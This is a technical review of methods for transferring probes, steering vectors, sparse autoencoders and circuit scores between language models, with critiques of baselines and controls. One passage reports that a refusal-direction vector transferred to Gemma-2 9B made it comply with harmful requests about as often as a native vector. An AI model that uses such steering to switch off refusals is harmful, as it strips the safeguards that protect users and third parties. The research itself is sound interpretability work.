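To compare translated steering with native steering, Puri and colleagues had a language model write 136 to 171 texts on each of ten concepts, such as gardening and video games. Each concept's native vector contrasts Llama's mean last-token activation on that concept's texts with its mean on the other concepts' texts. They computed the same contrast in Gemma's dictionary and translated it into Llama.

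Another language model then judged whether Llama's responses expressed the concept. If $r_\lambda$ is the share of responses that did so at strength $\lambda$, the score is

$$100 \times \max_\lambda \frac{r_\lambda - r_0}{1 - r_0},$$

which would be 100 if some strength put every response on topic. The last column below is the recovery fraction for the Procrustes map, with random directions as the floor.

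| Layer | Native | Random | Procrustes | Correlation | Covariance | Semantic Lens | Regression | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 2.6 | 19.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.19 |
| 12 | 48.6 | 2.9 | 38.4 | 21.4 | 15.3 | 10.6 | 4.3 | 0.78 |
| 19 | 51.1 | 1.9 | 36.7 | 16.5 | 8.8 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 0.71 |
| 25 | 34.1 | 2.6 | 28.4 | 9.5 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 38.3 | 2.6 | 37.8 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 0.99 |
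| Mean | 37.8 | 2.5 | 32.2 | 11.5 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 0.84 |

Random directions barely change the score, and the translated vectors keep most of the native effect at every layer. This is good evidence of causal agreement between models of different families.

The random directions score 2 or 3 instead of 0 partly because the formula takes the best result over several strengths, which lets chance variation raise the score. Every vector in the comparison, including the random ones, needs the same search over strengths, or the random baseline will be too low.

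The scores for individual layers are less certain than the mean. Puri and colleagues used 16 prompts per concept, or 160 responses in all, in their other steering experiment. With that many responses, scores of 20 and 38 would have standard errors of about three and four points, before counting differences between concepts. The translated vector's lead at layer 3 could therefore easily be noise, but its 14-point deficit at layer 19 is harder to dismiss.

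### Other maps as baselines

Random directions test whether pushing the activations in any direction would have the same effect. The other four maps use the same half a million pairs of activations, so they test whether the way of matching the models matters. Covariance and correlation measure how each target coordinate varies with each dictionary entry. Regression is ordinary least squares. Semantic Lens takes the texts that most activate a target coordinate and averages the dictionary's response to them. All four do much worse than Procrustes. Regression does worst on average, recovering only 6% of the native effect.

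None of these scores should serve as the floor, because all the maps were fitted to correctly matched texts and even a poor one may carry some information about the concept. The proper floor is the score of a map fitted to shuffled pairs, as in Murphy and Brostow's experiment. Shuffling removes the correspondence between texts but keeps whatever comes from the models' average activations. Puri and colleagues do not report such a map.

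Regression is also a weak baseline here because it has no ridge penalty and many dictionary entries are rarely active. By Emneby and colleagues' formula, a few of these rare entries could dominate each row of $T$, leaving the entries in the query with almost no influence.

The translation step may make this worse. Under Procrustes the rows of $T$ already have length 1, so scaling them changes nothing and $s$ is the usual transferred vector, up to its length. Under regression the scaling changes the relative sizes of the target coordinates, so the vector tested is not the one regression would normally produce. The comparison shows that Procrustes beats unpenalised regression in this procedure, which is a good reason to use it here. It gives little reason to prefer rotations in general, and Murphy and Brostow's ridge map did better than their rotation.

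The maps ranked differently on a retrieval test. For each of 454 neurons with reliable descriptions in the instruction-tuned Llama, Puri and colleagues built a query from 20 texts that activate the neuron and checked how high the right neuron ranked. The score is the mean of 1 divided by the rank. Procrustes reached 0.97, Semantic Lens 0.80, correlation 0.25 and regression 0.03. But at layer 19, where this test was run, correlation steers more than three times as well as Semantic Lens, so choosing between those two maps by retrieval, a measure of statistical agreement, would have meant picking the worse one for steering.

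The 0.97 is also a little less impressive than it looks. The random baseline of 0.0147 is what guessing among 454 candidates would give, so the search seems to have covered only the neurons that passed the selection, not the whole layer.

### A fair native reference

The native and translated vectors in the table came from the same labeled texts and the same recipe. They differ only in whether the direction was computed in Llama or translated into it from another model, so the native score is a fair reference for the map. Using the same texts also limits the practical conclusion. Puri and colleagues say the results indicate that concept steering can work "even when direct supervision in the subject model is unavailable", but supervision was available here, because anyone who has those texts can run them through Llama. That takes about 1,500 texts for all ten concepts, while fitting the map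 took 500,000 texts in both models.

The saving exists only when the query comes from the dictionary's labels alone. Puri and colleagues also tested such queries, comparing them with random directions but not with native vectors. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the Procrustes vectors scored between 5.0 and 6.6 at layers 3 to 25, while random directions scored between 2.9 and 5.0. At layer 30, the Procrustes vectors scored 31.0 and random directions 3.2. Steering at several layers together raised the Procrustes score to 41.8, compared with 2.7 for random directions. The base model showed a similar pattern. They concluded that steering through the dictionary is effective mainly in the final layers.

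At layer 19, the label-only query scored no better than a random direction (4.98 against 4.97), but a vector made from labelled texts scored 36.7 after translation to the same layer. Unless some other setting differed, the map can translate a working direction to the middle of the network, and the problem is the query. That seems plausible, because a query of ones and zeros doesn't account for how strongly each entry normally responds and leaves out any entry whose label didn't look relevant. Without the native and labelled versions, one would probably have attributed the low score to the map or the layers.

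So the right native reference depends on the claim. To evaluate the map, both vectors should start from the same examples, as they do here. To evaluate whether label-only steering can replace collecting examples, only the native vector should use examples, and the report should state how many beside the scores. The difference in scores then measures the effect of having no labelled data as well as the loss in the map.

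The choice of layer can change the answer just as much. Across the rows of the table, the recovery fraction ranges from 0.71 to 1.19. If each method uses its own best layer, the native vector scores 51.1 at layer 19 and the translated vector scores 38.4 at layer 12, for a fraction of about 0.74. Trying every layer for the translated vector but only one for the native vector can inflate the recovery fraction. Puri and colleagues avoid this by reporting all five layers. When a report gives only one number, the layer search should be equally wide for both vectors, and the final score should come from prompts not used in that search.

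The same goes for steering strength. The label-only experiment tried only strengths of 1, 10 and 50 in either direction, so it would miss the best result of a vector that works best at 25. Even a push away from the concept could raise the score if it put more responses on topic. A finer search would help, or one could match the vectors by the angle through which they turn the activations. Sadeghi and Becker's method of matching side effects is better still, because two vectors can turn the activations through the same angle and do very different amounts of damage.

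The score hardly reflects damage to the generated text. Under the judge's instructions, a literal mention of the topic counts as success. In one published example, steered towards Reddit comments, a joke breaks down into repeated statements that the speaker doesn't understand the joke. Measuring fluency for both the native and the translated vectors would show whether they damage the text equally in producing their effect.

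### Maps from activations, dictionary entries and output vectors

Two other groups transferred steering vectors within model families, with different maps and fewer controls. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) compared two maps from Gemma-2 2B to 9B, an affine map from the small model's activations and a map from the strengths of its dictionary entries. Vectors transferred with the second map steered better towards French, capital letters and mentions of dogs. Bello and colleagues attribute this to the information lost when the activation is used in place of the entries. A map from dictionary entries also avoids the rank limit that constrained Chen and colleagues' autoencoder, because it has far more inputs than the small model has coordinates.

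Bello and colleagues write the transferred vector as $vP + b$, although the offset $b$ should cancel when the vector is a difference between two activations. If they applied the formula as written, every transferred vector contains the same $b$, and some of the steering effect may come from $b$ instead of the behaviour's direction. Sending a random source vector through the same map would have tested this. For the steering experiments, they report results for native vectors and the unsteered model, but not for a random direction or a random map.

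The missing control matters a great deal for their multiple-choice tests. For 13 tasks, they measured how strongly the 9B model preferred one answer to the other on each question, and correlated these preferences under native and transferred steering. The mean correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.98. But the model favours one answer on some questions whatever the steering, and this alone produces a correlation. Even two vectors with no effect would give perfectly correlated preferences. Correlating the changes from the unsteered model would be more informative, and testing a random direction would show how much agreement to expect from any vector.

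The refusal experiment is more convincing. The transferred vector made the 9B model comply with harmful requests about as much as the native vector did, judging by 15 responses at each strength. General damage alone can't explain this effect, because garbled text would hardly count as harmful compliance. But a random direction might still weaken refusals somewhat.

Bello and colleagues did use a random control for a different claim, that the two models' dictionaries are linearly related. They fitted the 2B dictionary's 16,384 directions as linear functions of the 9B dictionary's, pairing the entries by number, and found a total error of about 114 (the square root of the summed squares). Random matrices of the same shape gave much larger errors. The size of the random entries decides what this means. If each dictionary direction has length 1, as is usual, the 2B matrix has a total length of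 $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$. A regression with 3,584 inputs and 16,384 rows removes a fraction $3{,}584/16{,}384 \approx 0.22$ of the squared length even when the two matrices are unrelated, which leaves

$$128\sqrt{1 - 0.22} \approx 113.$$

The observed error is about what chance would produce, and the random matrices probably did worse because their entries were larger. Random matrices with matched norms would have settled the question.

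A map can also be fitted to the models' output vectors instead of their activations, as Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) did by least squares in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*. Each token has one output vector, which a model compares with its final activation to compute how likely that token is. The fit requires two models with the same tokens, but no text. Lee and colleagues reason that a vector added at an earlier layer partly survives to the end in the residual stream, so a vector that promotes certain words in one model should promote the same words in the other after mapping. When they mapped a vector for short-sighted choices from Llama 3 8B to 3B, the tokens nearest to the mapped vector included "simpler" and "immediate".

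Lee and colleagues transferred vectors for seven behaviours between Llama 3 models and vectors for toxicity between GPT-2 models. In most cases the transferred vector behaved much like the target model's own vector. They also report GPT-2's toxicity without steering, but they don't compare the steering with a random direction or a random map. In the Llama tests the model chooses between two answers in shuffled order, which prevents a vector from succeeding by always favouring the same letter. The toxicity test has no similar safeguard against a vector that lowers toxicity by reducing the model's output to nonsense. The most important controls for that result would be a random vector of equal length and a fluency score.

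### Descriptions of mapped directions

An informal experiment from 2026 took 45 dictionary directions from an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, on subjects such as war, music and cooking, and mapped them into the activation space of Gemma-3-27B. It then gave them to Gemma's activation verbaliser, a language model trained to describe Gemma's activations in words. Qwen's own verbaliser described the original directions as the native reference.

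The map was a ridge regression fitted on 800 Wikipedia sentences, with another 200 held out. Ridge worked better than Procrustes here, whereas regression without a penalty did worse than Procrustes in the Atlas experiment. Mapped and actual activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.868 on the held-out sentences. This result also needs a baseline, such as always predicting the average activation, which might score well too because activations often share a large common component. The 800 training sentences span at most 800 of the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen's activations, and the map discards any part of a direction outside that span.

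Verbalisers write in a uniform style, so any two of their descriptions look somewhat alike. To correct for this, the experimenter measured how similar Gemma's description of each direction was to Qwen's description of the same direction, then subtracted its average similarity to Qwen's descriptions of the other 44 directions. The difference averaged 0.16, or 0.21 when the mapped direction was first mixed with an average Gemma activation, both clearly above zero.

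By the definition just given, the 0.21 is a lift over descriptions of other genuine directions, although the experimenter presents it as a lift over descriptions of random ones. Comparing with other genuine directions is a sensible control for style, and it shows that the descriptions depend on which direction was mapped. Random directions would test whether the verbaliser produces a confident, topical description of anything it receives, but the published results include no separate score for them.

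One direction had the label "food and recipes" in Qwen, but Gemma's own verbaliser described it as being about preparing mushrooms. Nobody would have noticed the error without this second description.

Even perfectly matching descriptions would show only statistical agreement, because the verbaliser describes a vector without changing what Gemma does. The mapped cooking direction may resemble Gemma's activations on recipes and still have no influence on what Gemma writes. Testing this would require adding the direction to Gemma's activations and checking whether its answers turn to cooking, compared with adding a direction from Gemma's own dictionary or random directions of the same length.

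## Sparse autoencoders moved between training runs and compared with random dictionaries

When Chen and colleagues moved an autoencoder from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M, it explained only 48% of the variance. The two models differ in width, depth and what they have learned, so it is hard to tell why it explained so little. Two training runs of one architecture, started from different random seeds, differ much less because they have the same width and tokens and learn from the same kind of data. If a tool works poorly after being moved between two such runs, the map used to move it is probably at fault.

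### One run's autoencoder on another run's activations

McCann tried this on five training runs of a toy model as well as on the nine copies of Pythia-70m. The toy model is a two-layer transformer of width 64 that reads sequences of brackets and tracks how deeply they nest.

Without a map, the autoencoder's explained variance on another run was negative (worse than guessing the mean) at every internal site of the toy model. With a larger dictionary, it fell as low as −6.56. In Pythia, the average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and was negative from the third layer onwards.

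McCann then fitted a Procrustes rotation on a single batch of activations and applied the same autoencoder to the rotated activations. In the toy model, explained variance rose to between 0.976 and 0.990, within 0.025 of the autoencoder's score on its own run. In Pythia, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. McCann's abstract reports the 0.025 margin for both architectures, but the detailed results support it only for the toy model.

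McCann doesn't describe a separate batch for testing the rotation. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the toy result, because a rotation at width 64 has only 2,016 free parameters and the batch held 1,024 sequences. But McCann tested the rotation on the same kind of text used to fit it, so the result doesn't show whether the rotation would work on text from a different distribution.

A control from the same experiment limits the result more. McCann fed the toy model's autoencoder random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and it explained 94 to 98% of the variance. The noise contains no features, so an autoencoder can explain this much variance from matching mean and covariance alone. Most of the recovery after rotation might therefore come from aligning the two runs' covariances. One could test this with a rotation that matches the principal axes of the two runs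 but chooses their signs at random. If this rotation scored nearly as well as the fitted one, explained variance would not show that the runs share features.

McCann also checked whether each dictionary entry responds to the same tokens in both runs. In Pythia, the correlation between an entry's strengths in the two runs averaged at most 0.08 without the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 with it, depending on the layer. With the rotation, 15 to 51% of entries had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation helps, but reusing the old label would be unsafe for many entries, even at layers where the reconstruction is excellent.

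### A rotation that looks random

The distance between a fitted rotation $R$ and the identity matrix $I$, which leaves everything where it is, follows from the trace of $R$ (the sum of its diagonal entries):

$$\|R - I\|_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R),$$

where $d$ is the width. A rotation drawn uniformly at random has a trace close to 0, so its distance should be close to $\sqrt{2d}$, or 32.00 for Pythia-70m. McCann's 56 fitted rotations averaged 31.99. Their eigenvalues also had the same distribution as those of random rotations.

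These two tests could miss some structure. For example, a matrix that moves every coordinate one place along has a trace of 0 and evenly spaced eigenvalues, so it would pass both. McCann rules out this case separately by showing that the fitted rotations are about as far from the nearest reshuffling of coordinates as a random matrix would be. The models could still have a weaker preference for their own axes, of the kind that *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* found, but to a first approximation, coordinates with the same number in different runs are unrelated.

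A direction copied to another run without a map is effectively a random direction. Its cosine similarity with the correct direction should average 0, with a typical magnitude of $1/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.04$. Copying without a map is therefore a minimal baseline, and beating it shows only that the map does better than chance.

The steering results are consistent with this but don't fully test it. McCann took vectors for sentiment, names in a sentence and the size of numbers from one Pythia run and added them unchanged to other runs. There they shifted the next-token probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original run. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but the measure used, KL divergence, has no sign, so it can't show that the vectors pushed the output in the opposite direction. Random vectors of the same length might have the same effect. McCann recommends rotating a vector before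 using it in another run but reports no steering with rotated vectors in Pythia, so whether they would have the same causal effect across runs remains untested.

Models that share weights are an exception. Some of the toy runs had identical, frozen output weights, and a vector for nesting depth moved between these runs without a map worked as well as it did in its original run.

### Seed-to-seed transfer as a positive control

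A positive control is a condition that must succeed if the apparatus works. If a dictionary mapped from Gemma to Llama scores poorly, the two families may not share the features, but the fitting text may also have been too short, the tokens wrongly paired, or the penalty on the map badly chosen. Running the same procedure between two seeds of one model is a positive control that helps separate these explanations. If the procedure fails there, we have little reason to expect it to work across families, and its failure across families is no evidence about whether they share features.

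The control has to use the same kind of map, amount of text and measure as the main experiment. It also has to use the same tool, because the autoencoder would have passed a control that component importance scores failed. McCann found that components' measured importance in one toy run correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 with their importance in another, even after a search for the best alignment of the weights.

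An even easier control is a copy of one tool with a known change. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, reordered an autoencoder's entries and rescaled their weights in a way that cancels out. The matching procedure found every entry again, and all 640 tested pairs passed the comparison of effects. Li also made copies in which each entry kept its output direction but was given another entry's rule for when to respond. None of those 640 pairs passed, which shows that the comparison can reject pairs as well as pass them.

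Moving an autoencoder between two checkpoints of a single run need not be easier than moving it between two seeds. McCann moved one from an early checkpoint of a Pythia run (step 3,000) to the final one (step 143,000). Explained variance at the middle layer was −0.86 without a map and 0.73 with a rotation, compared with 0.91 on the early checkpoint. The model had presumably learned a good deal between the two checkpoints, and a rotation can't add features that the dictionary lacks.

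### Building a random dictionary

Seed-to-seed transfer checks that a good procedure can succeed, but it is just as important to know how well a bad dictionary can score. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built three bad dictionaries by training autoencoders as usual, except that they kept one part of each at or near its random starting values.

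An autoencoder's encoder determines when each dictionary entry responds, and its decoder holds the direction that each entry adds to the reconstruction. In the frozen-decoder baseline, these directions are random and fixed, and the encoder learns to use them. In the frozen-encoder baseline, each entry responds to a fixed random direction, and only the threshold and the decoder learn. The soft-frozen baseline lets the decoder directions change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

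That last baseline came from an observation about ordinary training. One autoencoder explained 82% of the variance after a tenth of the training steps and 86% at the end. At the earlier point, most of its decoder directions still had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with their starting values. Much of the reconstruction therefore seems to come from learning to use nearly random directions.

This may also explain why the autoencoders that McCann trained separately on different Pythia runs matched so closely. At intermediate layers, over 99% of the entries had a counterpart in the other run with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average was above 0.9. If the runs' activations differ by a random rotation, the best match among 4,096 entries should have a similarity below 0.2. But if the autoencoders all started from the same random dictionary and changed only a little during training, their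 directions would match regardless of what the models had learned. This is a guess, because McCann does not say how the autoencoders were initialised. Training them from different random dictionaries would show whether it is correct.

### Random and trained dictionaries compared

Korznikov and colleagues trained their main autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. Each has 73,728 entries, about 160 of which are active on each token. The table shows means over three seeds for BatchTopK, an architecture that keeps only the strongest entries in each batch.

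| Measure | Trained | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder | Soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.570 | 0.475 | 0.785 |
| Probing with the best entry | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.638 | 0.659 |
| Probing with the best five entries | 0.849 | 0.797 | 0.731 | 0.723 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.554 | 0.641 | 0.728 |

To test interpretability, one language model described what activates a dictionary entry, and another used the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate it. The trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88, in a single run each, where guessing would score 0.5. Even with the frozen encoder, where every entry responds to a random direction, about 30% of entries scored above 0.7.

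The probing test chooses dictionary entries and trains a probe on them to detect properties such as sentiment or programming language, much as Chen and colleagues did. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of entries to choose from, some will correlate with almost any property by chance. The causal-editing test also chooses entries, using a mask trained on the model under test. It swaps the strengths of those entries for one city with their strengths for another, then checks whether the model places the first city in the second city's country while leaving its other attributes alone. In both tests, part of the score comes from labelled examples rather than from the dictionary, much as it does when one retrains a transferred probe.

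The abstract of *Sanity Checks* reports that the baselines match trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Each comparison uses the best baseline for that measure. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen autoencoder, and neither baseline does well on both. Across layers, models and architectures, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-entry probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. "Match" therefore overstates the baselines' performance in most of these comparisons, although many of the gaps are small.

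The soft-frozen dictionary is also questionable as a random baseline. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start has a remaining component of size $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ that training can point in any direction, so it can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any feature. Among 73,728 random directions at Gemma's width of 2,304, the closest one to a given feature would have a similarity of only about 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of reaching 0.8 with an arbitrary feature, but 0.6 may be plenty for editing a fact. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31, and the editing score then falls from 0.728 to 0.681. The frozen decoder is a cleaner baseline because its directions contain nothing learned.

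### A native score that is too easy to match

Suppose a dictionary transferred to Gemma-2 2B reaches an accuracy of 0.70 with its best entry. The native dictionary scores 0.721 and guessing scores 0.5, so the recovery fraction is

$$\frac{0.70 - 0.5}{0.721 - 0.5} \approx 0.90.$$

This looks like a successful transfer. With the frozen decoder as the floor, it becomes

$$\frac{0.70 - 0.692}{0.721 - 0.692} \approx 0.28,$$

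and even this number means little. The native score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.026, almost as much as the whole denominator. For JumpReLU, the other main architecture tested, the trained dictionary scored 0.704 and the better frozen decoder 0.702, which leaves nothing to recover. Where a random dictionary nearly matches a native one, a transferred dictionary can match it too without having carried anything over.

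The French steering vector in Gemma-2 9B was a weak native reference because the native tool worked badly. Here the native tool may be good, but the measure is weak. The problem isn't visible from the native score alone, since an interpretability score of 0.90 seems strong.

In causal editing, too, an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because the score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. At layer 19 of Gemma-2 2B, the trained autoencoder scored 0.512 and the baselines 0.491 to 0.509, so none did much better than leaving the model unchanged. At layer 12, the trained autoencoder was 0.22 above the do-nothing score and the frozen decoder was 0.05 above it, which is a useful gap.

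A frozen random decoder is in one respect a demanding baseline for a transferred autoencoder, because its encoder was trained on the target model and the transferred encoder was not. If the transferred autoencoder scores worse, its directions may still be better than random ones. One could check this by also freezing the transferred directions and training a new encoder for them on the target model. Any remaining difference would then come from the directions. Chen and colleagues' 48% for Pythia 160M needs a comparison of this kind, with the same number of active entries.

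### The verdict on autoencoders and the evidence against it

The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from February 2026, concluded that autoencoders "in their current state do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the revised version, Korznikov and colleagues conclude only that current measures can't show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, and they call their findings a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on autoencoders. The revised conclusion fits the evidence better, because when a random dictionary scores well on a test, a high score isn't good evidence of learned features, but the trained dictionary may still have learned real ones.

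Their experiment with artificial data shows that autoencoders can miss the real features. They generated activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with a few directions active at a time. When all directions were equally common, three of the four architectures explained about 70% of the variance, but one of these, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. When the directions differed realistically in frequency, TopK found 43% of them and the others found 7 to 9%, almost all among the most common.

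Other work supports the doubts about interpretability scores. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained the autoencoder normally but randomised the language model, and the entries were about as interpretable as those from a trained model. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) repeats this with GPT-2 and reports that the entries from the random model do not reappear when the autoencoder is retrained from another seed. Descriptions can therefore score highly even when there is no stable feature to describe.

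The closest thing to a contrary result comes from Li, who tested whether an entry has the same effect as its counterpart in another autoencoder. The models were image encoders, and the autoencoders came from different seeds but the same layer of the same encoder. Li paired the entries by the similarity of their directions, removed one entry's contribution from the activations and recorded the change $\delta$ in the encoder's output. Then Li did the same with its counterpart and recorded $\delta'$. A pair passed if

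$$\frac{\sum\|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2} \le 0.25,$$

with the sums taken over images that played no part in training. Between 12 and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, the layer and the size of the dictionary. When the second autoencoder had a frozen random decoder, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. When Li kept the trained autoencoders but shuffled which entry went with which, none passed either.

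So trained dictionaries do share something that random ones lack, but the random decoders were almost certain to fail. If one applies the same test to the entries' contributions at the edited layer, a pair can pass only if the similarity of the two directions, multiplied by the similarity of the two response patterns, is at least $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$. A random direction will essentially never be that similar to a learned one. The shuffled pairs and the copies with exchanged response rules are stronger controls because all their directions are learned.

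### Measures with enough room to test transfer

To test a transferred dictionary, a measure must separate native from random dictionaries by much more than its noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) estimated the noise by scoring one autoencoder repeatedly, on the same layer of Gemma-2 2B that Korznikov and colleagues used. For best-entry probing, two single scores must differ by at least 0.035 to be reliably different, but the trained autoencoder and the frozen decoder differ by only 0.029. Averaging over several runs would help, but the gap would still leave little room to grade a transfer. Interpretability scores also leave little room, because trained and soft-frozen autoencoders differ by 0.02 and the smallest reliable difference is 0.016.

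Probing with five entries is more promising. Its gap is 0.052 and its reliable difference is 0.012, though variation between training runs increases the second figure. Chanin recommends a newer version of the test with 113 datasets instead of 5, and found on artificial data that probing scores tend to rise with the number of true features an autoencoder has recovered. Causal editing can also work at a layer where the native dictionary scores well above 0.5.

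Explained variance has by far the largest gap relative to its noise, 0.28 with a standard deviation below 0.005, and Chanin found no other measure that separates autoencoders as cleanly as reconstruction error. Explained variance is useful for detecting a failed transfer, such as the one between McCann's unrotated runs. It is much less useful for confirming a successful one, given the toy autoencoder's score on noise and the high scores of autoencoders that missed nearly all the true features.

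Tests of individual entries leave the widest gap between the baseline and a perfect score. In Pythia, an entry's pattern of response has almost no correlation between unrotated runs, and a perfect transfer would bring the correlation close to 1. Li's comparison of effects also starts from zero for random dictionaries, and it measures causal agreement. However, two native autoencoders agreed on only 12% of pairs in one setting and 70% in another. A transferred dictionary that agrees with a native one on 12% of pairs might therefore be a complete success in the first setting or a poor result in the second. One has to train at least two native autoencoders to know which.

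A wide gap in scores is not useful if worse dictionaries score higher. The benchmark suite that Chanin examined also includes two tests that remove entries from the dictionary and check which probes get worse. In the versions that remove 500 entries, both scores fell as the autoencoder trained. A half-trained native dictionary would therefore score higher than a finished one, and a transferred dictionary could score higher than the native reference because it is worse.

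## Circuit scores moved from a smaller to a larger model

Probes, steering vectors and dictionaries consist of directions, so a map between two models' activations can transfer them. A circuit score is instead attached to a component, such as an attention head. Llama-3 1B has a total of 528 attention heads and feed-forward blocks, while Llama-3 3B has 700. Nothing in the architecture pairs a head in one model with a head in the other. Copying scores by position is unlikely to work, since McCann found that components' importance correlated only moderately even between training runs of one toy model.

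Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, train a matrix that converts the small model's circuit scores into scores for the large one. They report several controls for the matrix, so their paper is a good case for examining what such controls can establish.

### From source scores to a target circuit

The experiments use six tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), a sentence mentions two people and the model has to complete it with the right name. The multiple-choice task asks for the colour of an object described in the prompt. The others are addition, subtraction, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. Every prompt has a corrupted version with the same structure and a different answer.

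Shao and colleagues first score each component of the source model by attribution patching, with activations from the corrupted prompt as the replacements. Of the three versions they tried, the one that transferred best overall averages the gradients over several inputs between the corrupted and clean ones. The results below come from that version unless stated otherwise.

The scores form a row vector $s$, and a matrix $W$ turns them into a score for every component of the target model, $\hat s = sW$. From 1B to 3B, $W$ has $528 \times 700$ entries, or about 370,000. A sigmoid then squeezes each target score into a number between 0 and 1, $m_j = \sigma(\hat s_j)$, which sets how much of component $j$'s clean activation to restore while the target model runs on the corrupted prompt:

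$$\tilde A_j = m_j A_j^{\text{clean}} + (1 - m_j) A_j^{\text{corrupt}}.$$

Training adjusts $W$ to minimise

$$D_{KL}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{intervened}}) + \lambda \cdot \text{mean}(m).$$

The first term is small when the mixed activations reproduce the target model's normal output. Without the second term, $W$ could make the first term small by restoring everything.

Training uses no native circuits, but every step intervenes on the target model and measures the result. The method saves compute after training, when a new task needs only the source scores and one matrix multiplication.

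### Faithfulness and a floor of 0.25

To test a predicted circuit, Shao and colleagues keep the clean activations of the highest-scoring components and corrupt the rest. Let $g$ be the model's preference for the right answer over the answer that suits the corrupted prompt. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{g(C) - g(\emptyset)}{g(M) - g(\emptyset)},$$

where $g(M)$ is the preference of the intact model and $g(\emptyset)$ is the preference with every component corrupted. If these are 4 and −2, and the circuit alone gives 1, its faithfulness is 0.5. The formula has the same form as the recovery fraction, and it becomes unstable in the same way when the denominator is small. For addition in GPT-2 medium, one transferred circuit scored −1.09, probably because the model can hardly add in the first place. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025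 Shared Task*, avoid this by testing only models that get at least 75% of a task right.

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) summarises circuits of all sizes in a single number, the area under the curve of faithfulness against the share of components kept. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) lists the standard procedure's sizes as 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100%, and joins the points with straight lines.

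This explains why an untrained $W$ scores 0.25 on every task. At 100% the circuit is the whole model, so its faithfulness is 1 however bad the ranking. If every smaller circuit restores nothing, the line stays at 0 up to 50% and then climbs to 1, and the area of that last triangle is

$$0.5 \times \frac{0 + 1}{2} = 0.25.$$

The floor therefore comes from how the area is calculated. A score of 0.25 normally means that half of the model's components, chosen by that ranking, restored none of the behaviour. Results for random circuits agree with this. A CPR of 0.25 should leave an area of 0.75 between the curve and a perfect score of 1, and Arad and colleagues report 0.68 to 0.75 for random circuits in four language models.

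The same arithmetic helps in reading higher scores. If only the 50% circuit restores anything, and its faithfulness is $x$, then

$$\text{CPR} = 0.25 + 0.4x.$$

A CPR of 0.48, typical of the better transfers, could come from a circuit that needs half of all components to restore about 57% of the behaviour. Circuits with at most 5% of the components have a combined weight of only about 0.07 in the total, so a CPR in this range is little evidence of a small circuit.

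### What each control breaks

Shao and colleagues trained $W$ in three regimes. In the same-task regime, they trained and tested on different examples of one task. In the related-task regime, they trained on addition and tested on subtraction, or trained on one half of ARC and tested on the other, and vice versa. In the unseen-task regime, they trained on the five other tasks. The table gives the CPR of each circuit moved from Llama-3 1B to 3B, and of the native circuit and four controls.

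| | IOI | Multiple choice | Addition | Subtraction | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native circuit | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Transferred, same task | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Transferred, related task | – | – | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Transferred, unseen task | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Untrained $W$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
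| Scrambled source scores | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Permuted columns of $W$ | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Depth heuristic | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An untrained $W$ ranks the target's components arbitrarily, so it tests whether keeping any half of the model would do. It would not.

The depth heuristic replaces training with a rule that maps each source layer's scores to the two target layers at the most similar relative depth. The heuristic fails, so relative depth is not a sufficient explanation. But the rule seems to give every head in a layer nearly the same score. If so, it can only keep or drop whole layers, and almost any circuit built that way would fail.

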